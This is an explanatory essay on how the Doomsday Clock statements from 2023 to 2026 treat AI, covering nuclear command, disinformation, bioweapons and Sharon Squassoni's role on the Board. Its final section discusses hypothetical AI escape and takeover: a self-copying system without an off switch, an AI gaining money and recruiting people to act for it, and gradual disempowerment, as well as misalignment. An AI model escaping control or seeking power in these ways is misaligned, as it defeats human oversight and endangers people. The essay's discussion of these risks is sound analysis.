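# Artificial intelligence in the Doomsday Clock statements since 2023, and Sharon Squassoni's part in them

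## How the Doomsday Clock is set, and Sharon Squassoni's part in it

The Doomsday Clock is a symbol of how close humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making. Each January, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website, announces the setting in minutes or seconds to midnight and publishes a statement explaining it. The Science and Security Board (the Board), a panel of experts, chooses the setting and issues the statement. The Clock began as a warning about nuclear weapons, but the Board now also weighs climate change, biological threats and "disruptive technologies", a category that includes artificial intelligence (AI), disinformation, space weapons and hypersonic weapons. Sharon Squassoni, a nuclear policy specialist at George Washington University, joined the Board in 2014 and was its co-chair in 2022, when she gave an unusually plain public account of how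 it works.

### From seven minutes to 85 seconds

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin in 1945. It began as a newsletter, first published that December, according to *Hands of Doomsday Clock now 90 seconds from midnight*, a report from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. By June 1947 the newsletter was becoming a magazine, and the painter Martyl Langsdorf designed a clock for the cover, with its hands at seven minutes to midnight.

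The latest statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), ends with a timeline of every Clock setting. The hands have moved 27 times, 19 of them toward midnight. They last moved away from midnight in 2010. The table lists some of the settings and summarizes the Bulletin's reasons for them.

| Year | Time to midnight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First Clock, to convey the urgency of nuclear dangers |
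| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test, fears about Iran, climate change |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Failure of world leaders to address the largest threats |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, with information warfare compounding both |
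| 2023 | 90 seconds | Largely the war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | No change, because the danger remained unprecedented |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | A one-second move as a signal of extreme danger |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive and nationalistic major powers, and a failure of leadership |

Climate change became part of the assessment in 2007, according to *Doomsday Clock Reveals Time Is Ticking to Restore Civilization* (Erickson, 2022), an article in GW Today, George Washington University's news service. The hands moved in whole minutes until 2017, when the Board set them at two and a half minutes to midnight. The Board switched to seconds in 2020, and the hands have moved a total of 15 seconds since then.

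The reasons given in the timeline do not include AI, even for 2023 to 2026. The closest entries concern information technology. In 2020 the Board called cyber-enabled information warfare a "threat multiplier", meaning something that makes other dangers more likely or harder to manage. The full statements discuss AI, and the Bulletin's press release for 2025 listed it among the factors behind the setting, but the Board has not presented AI as the main cause of any move of the hands.

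### What midnight stands for

The Bulletin's texts do not give midnight a single definition. In the 2026 statement, it is "the imagery of apocalypse", which the Clock's creators combined with the countdown to a nuclear explosion. The Board was more exact in its 2022 statement, when Squassoni and Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago, were co-chairs. It wrote that the Clock was as close as it had ever been to "civilization-ending apocalypse". *At doom's doorstep* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), the Bulletin's press release, repeated the line. Three years later, the headline of another Bulletin press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), put the Clock at its "closest ever to human extinction".

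A nuclear war could destroy governments, trade and most large cities but leave survivors, so it would count as midnight if midnight means the end of civilization, but not if it means human extinction. Reporters have used both meanings. Erickson wrote of the end of civilization, while Physics World's *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) has "humanity-ending catastrophe". The word "extinction" appears in the 2025 headline but not in the text below it, where the Board's own term is "catastrophe". The end of civilization is therefore the safer reading, and it allows the Clock to cover threats that could end civilization without killing everyone.

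### How the Board reaches a setting

A vote in 2008 split the Bulletin's original board of directors into a Governing Board and the present panel of experts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' page *Science and Security Board*. The panel's first duty is to set the Clock. Its members also speak to the press for the Bulletin, advise its editors and monitor man-made threats to human existence. Physics World counted 22 members in January 2023. The 2026 statement includes biographies of 17 people, but one of them, the chair of the Governing Board, does not help set the Clock. The Science and Security Board consults a separate Board of Sponsors before it decides. In 2026, the sponsors included eight Nobel laureates.

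Squassoni described the procedure to Erickson in January 2022, eight days after that year's announcement. The Board meets twice a year. Its members ask whether the world is better off than it was last year, and where it stands "in the sweep of time". They rely on their judgement to convert the answers into seconds, not on an algorithm or measurement. Over the years, the members have included climate scientists, nuclear experts, biologists, journalists and former military officers.

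Unlike the question about last year, which concerns change over twelve months, the question about the sweep of time concerns the level of danger over decades, so a fairly good year may do little to change the answer. In 2022, for example, the Board left the hands at 100 seconds even though the United States had rejoined the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization and extended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with Russia, and more than four billion people had received a COVID-19 vaccine. In the press release, Squassoni explained that the positive developments of 2021 had failed to counteract negative long-term trends. Erickson's article gives a somewhat different explanation, that factors that might have moved the hands either way were still unknown, such as the outcome of the Biden administration's unfinished review of nuclear policy.

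In the same press release, Scott Sagan, a political scientist on the Board, said that the Clock responds to action or inaction, not to signs of good intentions. By that rule, an unfinished review or a promise to regulate should not move the hands. But this is one member's rule, and nothing in Squassoni's account suggests that the Board applies it as a fixed test.

Squassoni also stressed to Erickson that the setting is a metaphor, meant as a warning and not a projection. A projection would give a date or a probability, and 85 seconds is neither. In 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Bulletin likewise told readers, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near," though it thought they had reason for deep alarm. But in 2015 and 2016 the Board called the probability of global catastrophe "very high", which is a vague sort of forecast. Holz described the aim more modestly in the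 2025 press release, as starting a global conversation about existential threats.

The setting rests on judgement, so the Board's membership matters, and its expertise in AI is recent. None of the 18 biographies on its page in April 2024 gave AI as a field of research. The closest match was Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who worked on cybersecurity and information warfare. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies abstraction and analogy in people and in AI systems, is on the 2026 list but was not on the 2025 one. In June 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board* (2026), announced two more members, neither of whom was on the Board when it chose 85 seconds. Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons, also serves on the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic. Lin was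 returning after serving from 2016 to 2025.

### Squassoni's career and offices

Squassoni came to the Board from arms control. She describes herself as a political scientist who has always gravitated toward technical issues. She has a first degree from the State University of New York at Albany and master's degrees from the University of Maryland and the National War College. She worked for eight years at the State Department and the now-defunct Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. From 2002 to 2007 she advised Congress on weapons of mass destruction at the Congressional Research Service, according to *Principal Investigator*, a biography from the Nuclear Boundaries Initiative at George Washington University.

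Squassoni then worked at think tanks, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace from 2007 and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, where she ran the Proliferation Prevention Program from 2010 to 2017. She joined George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs in January 2018. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), a science advocacy group, hired her to direct its Global Security Program from June 2020. By January 2022 she was again a research professor at the university.

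Squassoni studies the spread of nuclear weapons and the risks of nuclear energy, particularly the facilities that make and process reactor fuel, some of which can also produce material for bombs. She has testified to Congress on American nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia and China. According to her Elliott School of International Affairs faculty page, *Sharon Squassoni*, she is now researching North Korea, the risks of new nuclear energy, and the connection between climate change and national security.

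As a member of the Board, Squassoni took part in the January 2018 announcement, when the Clock was set to two minutes to midnight. *Sharon Squassoni Joins Elliott* (Elliott School of International Affairs, 2018) mentions that this had put her in the news. In 2022 she and Holz were co-chairs, and she presented that year's decision to the public. *Doomsday Clock holds steady as global threats persist* (Nuclear Threat Initiative) quotes her as saying that the Clock was holding steady, "but steady is not good news".

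The end of her time as co-chair is harder to date. Spinazze (2022), writing for the Bulletin, still called Squassoni and Holz co-chairs on 1 December 2022. A photograph published by New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) shows Squassoni helping to unveil the Clock at the National Press Club in Washington on 24 January 2023. Her faculty page includes an opinion article from the same day, on the move to 90 seconds, which she wrote with Holz and Jerry Brown, the former governor of California and the Board's executive chair. The shared byline makes it likely, but not certain, that she was still co-chair. The press release for the announcement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), does not quote her.

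By April 2024 the Board's page listed Holz as chair, with no co-chair, and did not list Squassoni as a member. Her time as co-chair therefore ended between December 2022 and April 2024, probably after the January 2023 announcement. A closer date would require a notice of her departure. Even that might not be enough, because Spinazze thanked Sivan Kartha, a climate researcher, as an outgoing member in December 2022, and the Bulletin still introduced him as a member in its January 2023 press release.

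It is unclear whether Squassoni was on the Board when it kept the Clock at 90 seconds in January 2024. Holz was chair for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025), and there is no evidence that Squassoni was on the Board that year. The 2026 list does not include her, and her faculty page lists the Board among her previous positions. She therefore took part in the decisions up to 2022 and very probably in the 2023 decision, but not in the latest one.

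### Her recorded views

Squassoni also told Erickson that disinformation worried her because governments find it harder to put measures in place against man-made threats when people disagree about basic facts. She said the political motives behind much of the misinformation added "another layer of complication". In 2023 and 2024 she took part in seminars in Manila, Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur on disinformation about weapons of mass destruction.

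Asked what would bring the Clock to midnight, Squassoni said that an exchange of all nuclear weapons was possible but highly unlikely. She expected a slow march toward midnight instead, driven mainly by climate change and public health crises, and pointed to extreme weather, greenhouse gas emissions and viruses. A nuclear specialist, she had already called climate change the longer-term threat in her 2018 interview with the Elliott School.

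The 2022 interview took place about four weeks before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Board next moved the Clock by ten seconds, largely in response to that war and the risk of nuclear escalation. Squassoni helped present that decision, but she had not necessarily changed her mind. An unlikely danger can still be grave enough to justify a stronger warning, and she had described the Clock as a warning from the start.

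Very little of Squassoni's public record concerns AI. In the 2018 interview, she named AI and bioengineering as emerging technologies that would test people's ability to manage them, in ways they might not yet understand. The remark was general, and she made it years before large language models (AI systems trained on text that produce and analyse language) became a public concern. Her faculty page lists papers, articles, testimony and selected lectures up to 2024, but none has a title about AI. The closest is an April 2024 paper on the national security risks of new nuclear energy, a field that includes reactors for data centres, but neither AI nor data centres appears in its title. She may well have discussed either in a talk or interview that the page leaves out.

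Squassoni's membership of the Science and Security Board does not show what she wrote or thought about AI. The Board issues its statements collectively, with John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, as editor, and members do not sign individual passages. The member quoted on AI in the Bulletin's 2025 press release was Lin, and no source credits Squassoni with any passage on the subject. Her worry about disinformation resembles what the Board later wrote about AI and the corruption of information, but many people shared that worry, and the resemblance is not evidence that she wrote those lines or agreed with them.

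## What the statements say about AI in war, information and biology

The 2023 statement, which Sharon Squassoni helped to present, came out less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and does not name AI. The term is missing from both the main text, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023), and the detailed sections that follow it in the Russian edition, *Время беспрецедентной опасности* (2023). The technology section covers disinformation, surveillance in China, cyberattacks, open-source intelligence, satellites and combat drones. It also reports some good news, including that American voters had mostly rejected election deniers in 2022 and that Russian cyberattacks had failed to coerce Ukraine.

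A year later, the main text of the statement, which the news site YubaNet (2024) reprinted, had a separate heading for AI, "The dangers of AI". The Board called the advance of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) one of the most significant technological developments of the year. The table shows where AI appears in each statement.

| Year | Main text | Detailed section on disruptive technologies |
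|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not named | Not named |
| 2024 | Its own heading, and a passage under biological threats | Named in 7 of 9 paragraphs |
| 2025 | Passages on biology, military decisions and disinformation | Named in 4 of 7 paragraphs |
| 2026 | The opening paragraph, passages on biology, defence, regulation and disinformation, and two of the four remedies | Named in 6 of 9 paragraphs |

By this crude measure, AI took up the largest share of the technology section in 2024. It has since appeared in other parts of the statement too. In 2026 the Board named AI among several "apocalyptic dangers" in its opening paragraph and mentioned its military uses in the nuclear section. The 2026 press release, which the disarmament group CNDP India reproduced, lists AI among the year's major factors.

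The Board already discussed AI on the battlefield and in social media in 2024, in the detailed technology section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger*. It described extensive military use of AI in intelligence, surveillance, simulation and training. It also warned that AI could speed up the corruption of information, and criticized the social network X for abandoning most of its measures against online impersonation. The 2025 statement added reports of AI helping to select targets in actual wars.

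### AI in war and nuclear command

In 2024 the Board was particularly concerned about lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and destroy targets without human intervention. It noted that the United States planned to deploy thousands of non-nuclear autonomous weapon systems within two years. The Board repeated the plan in the full 2025 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), and again gave the timeline as two years. The 2026 statement does not mention the plan or whether the weapons were deployed.

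The 2025 statement cites multiple reports of AI in weapons targeting in Ukraine, and a report that Israel had used an AI-based system to create target lists in Gaza. Officers may check every entry on such a list, so its use does not show that a machine decided whom to attack. The Board did not say how closely officers checked the lists. It asked how far countries would let machines make military decisions, including those about nuclear weapons.

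The Board had already warned in 2024 against putting AI in control of nuclear weapons, though it gave no example of a country planning to do so. In 2025 it wrote that, according to public statements, Russia planned to use AI in nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems a state uses to oversee its nuclear weapons and to order and carry out a launch). It also reported that the head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, had said a human would always make the final decision, but AI might become part of decision-support systems. Such software gathers or sorts information, or recommends an action, before a person decides.

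The Bulletin's 2026 section on disruptive technologies repeats the Strategic Command remark almost word for word and still calls it recent. It drops the claim about Russia's nuclear plans and adds a warning that heavy dependence on "black-box systems" could be dangerous even if a human is always involved in the decision. Users of a black-box system can see its answer but not how it reached that answer.

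The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) explains how such dependence could develop. It summarizes a one-day workshop in February 2025 with 30 specialists from government, universities, think tanks and funding bodies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, paid for the workshop, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote the chapter on how people respond to machines.

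According to the report, American early warning already uses AI, mainly older, rule-based software that combines data from several sources. It is unclear whether the military uses generative AI anywhere in nuclear command and control. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, which leaves time to set limits before it is modernized. The participants knew of no American guidance for judging which uses are acceptable. They saw little danger in using AI to predict when a part will fail, because staff have time to check the prediction. They worried much more about war planning, targeting and decision support, where real data may be scarce and time short.

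Suppose a satellite photographs activity at a foreign missile base during a crisis. An AI system classifies the activity by comparing it with its training data, some of which may come from simulated crises because real ones are rare. It can make a mistake if the scene is unlike anything in the data, or if an adversary has tampered with the data. The commander sees only the result, so much depends on how the screen presents it. The Federation contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a red flashing box reading "missile launch preparation detected". Missiles can arrive within minutes, so there may be no time for anyone to check the images independently. If the commander then approves a response, a human has made the decision, but it is based on a classification that nobody verified.

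The underlying problem is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement even when the output is wrong. Research in other fields suggests that people rely on technology more when the stakes are high and time is short. People can resist this bias, as Stanislav Petrov did on 26 September 1983. Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when the Oko warning system reported several American missile launches. He judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. Aguirre expects the bias to be particularly hard to resist with AI.

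False alarms were a danger long before the present debate, as Petrov's alarm from a Cold War warning system shows. AI could increase that danger by giving an officer a confident interpretation instead of a raw signal, which would leave the officer less to question. Some participants thought AI might also help by giving leaders more time to decide or by correcting their biases. Others replied that quicker analysis could encourage quicker decisions and leave both sides less time. Changes in doctrine or organization might also give leaders more time, but the participants knew of no agreed way to compare these options with AI.

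The case for the Board's warning therefore rests on research in other fields and on expert judgement, not on a known failure of AI in nuclear command. The workshop participants called for more research into how people react to different ways of presenting information. The Board wrote only that too much dependence "could present a serious danger", which is fair given the evidence.

AI could also raise nuclear risks without playing a part in a launch decision. In 2025 the Board noted that the American military was asking contractors to put AI into non-nuclear command systems. According to the Federation's report, nuclear and conventional command systems increasingly overlap, so a tool built for conventional war could influence nuclear decisions. AI that made American targeting much better could also lead Russia or China to fear a strike that destroyed most of their nuclear weapons before they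 could use them. The Board does not discuss this second danger in its 2025 or 2026 technology sections.

### AI and the corruption of information

In 2024 the Board wrote that AI-enabled corruption of information might help prevent the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It repeated the claim in 2025 and called the spread of false information and conspiracy theories a "potent threat multiplier". It added that AI was making false material easier to spread and harder to detect.

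The Board's wording on AI and information became more confident in 2026. In the detailed sections of 2024 and 2025, the Board wrote that distortion of information by AI "may be an important factor" in the failure to deal with other threats. In 2026 it wrote that this distortion "will likely remain an important obstacle", which implies that it already is one. The Board gave no measurement of the effect in any of these years.

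The claim is true only if AI increases the amount or persuasiveness of false material, people believe that material, and their beliefs stop governments from doing something they would otherwise have done. The Board's examples are mostly about making and spreading falsehoods. In 2025 it cited reports that Chinese and Russian campaigns had attempted to subvert the 2024 American elections, but did not say that they had changed any votes. In 2026 it wrote that Russia and China had used deepfakes (realistic fake videos) and that many platforms were retreating from their commitments to moderate content.

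In 2026, the Board criticized President Trump for distributing AI-generated videos about "medbeds", a supposed health care concept that it traced to a conspiracy theory about UFOs. The episode shows that AI-made falsehoods can reach the public from the highest level of government, but not that the videos changed health policy or weakened the response to a disease. A leader's decision to spread a falsehood also matters at least as much as the software that made the video.

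The clearest case of falsehood affecting policy comes from the 2023 statement, which does not mention AI. The Department of Homeland Security had proposed a Disinformation Governance Board, but opponents forced the department to withdraw the plan. According to the statement, they used willful misrepresentation and personal attacks. If that account is right, false claims can stop a government from acting, and in this case they did so without any known help from AI. The statement also reports that voters had rejected election deniers, so false claims do not always work.

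Even with better data, it would be hard to isolate AI's contribution to the failure to deal with global threats, which the Board also blames on nationalism, rivalry between major powers and the Trump administration's hostility to renewable energy. A government can obstruct climate policy for economic or ideological reasons even when its voters are well informed. A convincing test would have to compare societies or periods with similar politics but different exposure to AI-made falsehoods. Until there is such evidence, the claim is a plausible hypothesis, and nothing the Board presented justifies the firmer wording of 2026.

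In 2024 the Board wrote that AI, sensors and other information technologies were helping authoritarian governments to monitor citizens, persecute dissenters and censor what people see. The 2023 statement had also raised surveillance as a concern but did not link it to AI. The technology sections of 2025 and 2026 do not mention surveillance, although the Board gave no reason to think that the problem had eased.

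### AI and biological weapons

The Board was worried about individuals misusing biology before it mentioned AI. In 2023 it wrote that biological information allowed anyone with the necessary abilities to work with and produce dangerous pathogens. In 2024 it warned that large language models might enable people without the know-how to identify, acquire and deploy harmful biological agents. In its 2024 section on biological threats, the Bulletin added that the potential for such misuse had become "far more apparent" over the previous six months.

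In 2025, the Board shifted its emphasis to the design of new weapons, warning that AI had increased the risk of terrorists or countries designing biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It wrote about this at length in the full 2026 statement and was more specific about the tools. Some can design new proteins, both beneficial and harmful. Others, called genome language models, work with genetic sequences much as a chatbot works with text, and can design new viruses that function. The Board did not say which viruses, or whether any could infect people. It argued that the risk had grown because there were few safeguards against misuse and because surprise favours an attacker.

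Helping a beginner make a known agent is a different problem from helping a specialist design a new one. A beginner with good instructions may still fail at the laboratory work, while a specialist may be able to do that work and need help only with the design, so little can be learned about specialists from evidence about beginners. The 2026 biology section covers both problems, since it also mentions AI tools that provide easier access to previously developed agents.

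*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 novices working in a laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the fear that the chatbots of that time could readily turn an untrained person into a competent laboratory worker. It is stronger evidence than a written test would provide, because the participants had to do the work by hand.

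A trial of this size can miss a small effect, so the lack of a statistically significant result does not prove that the help made no difference. The participants were novices, so the result cannot show how much an expert would gain. It also does not apply to the protein and genome design tools that worried the Board in 2026, or to later language models.

A trial with models from mid-2025 leaves a serious gap, because the technology changed quickly and the trial does not cover later models. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, a report on the abilities and risks of one of its models. The company treats the model as reaching the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that are not novel; the higher threshold concerns novel ones. This is a developer's judgement about its own product, and it does not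 show that anyone has used the model to make a weapon. But it means that the trial is not enough reason to dismiss the Board's 2024 warning about access to known agents. It provides less support for the warning about entirely new pathogens.

### The remedies

The Board's remedies for AI were general at first. In 2024 it called for wider global governance of AI, with countries agreeing first on which areas need rules, such as military and biotechnology applications, and then on what the rules should be and how to carry them out. It welcomed the European Union's proposed regulation, an executive order by President Biden, the Bletchley Declaration (endorsed by 28 countries) and a political declaration on the military use of AI (supported by 51). In the main text it called the first efforts "only tiny steps". It also noted that the executive order, which included measures against the use of AI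 to engineer dangerous biological materials, was not legally binding.

In the biology section of its 2025 statement, the Board wrote that governments and scientists hesitated to restrict AI in biological research for fear of missing breakthroughs. It then listed ways to reduce biological threats, including better disease surveillance and slower growth in the number of high-containment laboratories, but the list does not mention AI.

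By 2026 the Board thought policy was moving in the wrong direction. The Trump administration had revoked the executive order, and the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the European Union to delay or weaken parts of its AI Act. Two of the four remedies in the Bulletin's main text now concerned AI. One was international agreements and national regulations to make it less likely that anyone would use AI to create biological threats. In the detailed section, the Board added that government and industry should cooperate on this, because companies had few if any incentives to put safety first. On information, the Board called for controls on deepfakes and appropriate governance of AI and social media platforms, but did not say what either would involve.

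The other AI remedy in the main text was for the United States, Russia and China to discuss "meaningful guidelines" for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States, Britain, France and China have already said that humans should control nuclear weapons, and Russian officials seem to hold a similar view. There is no agreement on what human control means in practice. Guidelines that only repeated the principle would not address the danger of black-box systems, because a human still makes the decision when using them. The Federation's own recommendations are more specific. It would keep AI out of launch authority altogether, train staff to question AI systems under stress, and require planners to check whether a simpler upgrade or a change in doctrine could bring the same benefit at less risk.

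## Whether AI is an existential threat in its own right

Most of the Board's warnings about AI treat it as a threat multiplier. It is harder to say whether AI could cause a catastrophe by itself, even in a world without nuclear weapons. The Board answers this question most fully in the detailed technology section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2024 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2024).

### The launch-button argument

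The Board began by noting that experts disagreed. Some feared existential risks from further rapid advances in AI. Others thought such risks highly speculative and a distraction from the harm AI already does. The Board then made an argument of its own, which has three steps:

1. AI can threaten people physically only through a link to devices that change the state of the physical world.
2. Connecting ChatGPT to "the metaphorical nuclear launch button" would certainly create an existential threat, but that threat would come from nuclear weapons, not from AI.
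3. The danger therefore lies in bad human decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems.

The Board also gave a real example of such a link. In work published in December 2023, researchers connected language models to an autonomous laboratory, where robots made new materials.

The emphasis differs in the main text of the same statement, where the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems, particularly nuclear weapons, could pose "a direct existential threat to humanity". The two passages are compatible, since human decisions create the danger in both. But a reader of the main text could easily conclude that AI becomes an existential threat once it controls nuclear weapons, which contradicts the detailed section. The progressive news site Common Dreams (2024) quoted the sentence from the main text but left out the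 launch-button argument.

In 2025, the Board no longer mentioned the launch button and broadened its first premise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that AI can pose a physical threat only if it is linked to a device or "to decisions that humans make" about the physical world. In 2024, the Board had only reported the debate over whether large language models could be an existential threat on their own. It now called the idea "highly speculative", but expected the dangers to increase with each generation of models.

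### The weapon and the cause

The first premise is true, but it rules out very little. Heads of government also do most physical harm through other people and their machines, yet they can still be dangerous. The danger from AI depends on how many such links exist and how easily an AI system could gain new ones.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to the Board within a week. In its *Response to the 2024 Doomsday Clock announcement* (2024), the centre agreed that connections to physical devices add significantly to the risk from AI, and said that more needed to be done about the potential harms of releasing new systems. It also thought that the dispute over whether AI poses an existential risk was not helping anyone assess the danger better.

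The second premise depends on what counts as a cause. In February 2026 Daniel Holz, the Board's chair, discussed a similar case with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks uncontrollable AI is the greatest threat to humanity. Holz imagined an AI system that has complete control of nuclear weapons and launches them because it "hallucinates something". He asked whether nuclear weapons or AI would then have ended civilization, but did not answer. When they discussed climate change, however, he suggested comparing a world with climate change to a world without it.

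The same comparison works for the launch button. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 percent without the AI system and 3 percent with it. Nuclear weapons would cause every death, and getting rid of them would remove all of the risk, but disconnecting the AI would remove two-thirds of it. Both are causes, so the Board was wrong to conclude that the threat would come from the weapons and not from AI. If AI software instead caught false alarms that officers would have missed, the chance of war might fall below 1 percent.

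But this test shows only that AI contributes to a danger, as many other things do. In 2026, for example, the Board wrote that the rise of autocracies was not in itself an existential threat but acted as a "threat accelerant". By that standard, AI in nuclear command is a threat multiplier. AI would be an existential threat in its own right only if it could cause a catastrophe in a world without nuclear weapons.

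A pathogen that nobody could have designed without AI is harder to classify. If a chatbot connected to nuclear weapons is dangerous because of the weapons, then the threat here would come from the pathogen. But unlike nuclear weapons, this pathogen would not exist without AI. The threat would also depend on a person who wanted to use it. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that named malicious use of AI, along with nuclear war, as a possible but unlikely cause of human extinction this century. Malicious use is a different danger from an AI system that nobody controls, so evidence that one is a threat does not show that the other is.

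### Influence without a decision to grant it

The third premise is the weakest. People decide to build and use AI systems, but a system could gain influence without anyone deciding to put it in control.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could trigger a nuclear war through the people it advises, by amplifying leaders' cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis. Herbert Lin was on the Board when it published the launch-button argument. In the case he and Paul Slovic describe, no one connects AI to a weapon. Their warning fits the Board's 2025 wording, which includes human decisions, much better than the 2024 wording.

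AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical about AI's role. It overstates the case by attributing the move to 85 seconds to fear of AI in nuclear decision-making, since the Board mainly blamed aggressive major powers and a failure of leadership.

A system could also spread through computer networks. Shapira described a company or private researcher forgetting to include an off switch in a program that runs for a long time without help, copies itself like a virus and takes over other people's computers. He compared it to the Morris worm of the 1980s. Robert Morris, who wrote the worm and deliberately released it, had intended it to stop spreading, but a bug kept it going and by then he could not fix it. The worm took over all those machines without anyone deciding to give it control of them. A capable AI system might gain access to physical devices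 in the same way, as human hackers already do.

The Morris worm shows that a program can escape its author's control, but not that the loss of control must be permanent. It had no aims, and the internet recovered. When Holz asked what would happen after an AI system escaped, Shapira replied that it would do whatever it wanted. He added that nobody knows how to give such a system reliable aims, or how to make sure it passes them on when it rewrites its own code. Holz agreed that all of this was a concern but said he was "more fuzzy" about what would come next.

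That is a serious gap in Shapira's scenario, and the Board's first premise is useful here. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how a program on stolen computers could do physical harm all over the world while people tried to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI, try to explain this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a system with internet access could get money, pay or persuade people to act for it, and eventually build its own technology. The first steps need no new kind of machine, but the last ones and the prediction that everyone would die depend on abilities far beyond those of people.

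People could also lose control gradually. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) describes both a sudden "rogue AI" event and gradual disempowerment. In the gradual version, companies and governments might hand over one task after another because AI is cheaper or better, until people no longer have enough influence to reverse the process. Each decision might be sensible by itself, so it would be misleading to blame a single bad one. The essay's author thinks extinction may be more likely than not and wants an international ban on more powerful systems. But the gradual account is plausible without that estimate, and could end in a loss of political control well short of extinction.

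*Today's AI Threat*, published in 2024 by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, also objects to comparing AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. It warns that this comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race, and suggests nuclear winter as a closer parallel.

### The Board's view and the missing word

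Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president and chief executive, spoke at a public event at the University of Chicago on 6 February 2024, two weeks after the Board published the launch-button argument. She said the Board was "not yet convinced" that AI was an existential threat, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. In a recording of the remark that Shapira played in 2026, she adds that the Board was not yet convinced that AI was more than "just a tool that individuals still have control over". Her reason is close to the third step of the launch-button argument.

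Holz agreed with Bronson at the event, saying the uncertainty was too great for him to see AI as a current existential threat. But he did call misinformation and disinformation an existential threat because they make it hard to know what is real, not because social media would wipe out humanity directly. AI would also qualify by that looser standard, since the Board believes it makes disinformation worse. The disagreement in 2024 was therefore partly about the meaning of "existential threat".

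The Chicago Maroon still called Holz co-chair, so he may have shared the post, possibly with Sharon Squassoni, when the Board published the argument. But the newspaper could have used an old title.

In January 2026 the Board included "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" in a list of apocalyptic dangers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called these dangers "existential risks" in the next sentence of the main text. This is a stronger statement than Bronson's, though "potential" leaves some doubt. The Board did not explain what had changed. The detailed section, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), contains neither the launch-button argument nor the 2025 version of the first premise.

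Shapira complained to Holz that the Board had never explicitly acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Holz replied that the Board did discuss it. "We may not explicitly list it," he said, but it was one reason for the Board's growing concern about AI. He also said that he read the statement's calls for regulation and guardrails as motivated by the alignment problem and the need for an off switch. The table compares these claims with the relevant texts.

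| Text | AI as an existential danger | Closest passage to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, main text | Experts disagree, but AI control of nuclear weapons could be a direct threat | Some experts' fears about further rapid advances |
| 2024, technology section | Highly contested, and the launch-button threat comes from the weapons | The same fears, with no mechanism |
| 2025, technology section | Highly speculative for language models on their own | Dangers will grow with later models |
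| 2026, main text | A potential threat, listed among existential risks | Concerns about accuracy and hallucination |
| 2026, technology section | Not discussed | Too much dependence on black-box systems |

Shapira is right about the wording. None of these texts mentions misalignment or an off switch, or describes a system that resists its users or escapes their control. Hallucination is a failure of accuracy, and neither it nor dependence on a black-box system requires an AI with its own aims. The 2026 remedies for AI concern biological threats and military use, and the Board's call for better governance of AI is about false information.

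Holz may still be right about the Board's private discussions, since he is in a position to know and a short statement cannot cover everything the Board considered. But readers cannot tell from the statements that misalignment worries the Board, let alone how much. Holz personally put the chance of losing control to superintelligent AI by 2050 at 10 or 20 percent, and the statements contain no comparable estimate. He expected future statements to be more specific about the different dangers of AI.

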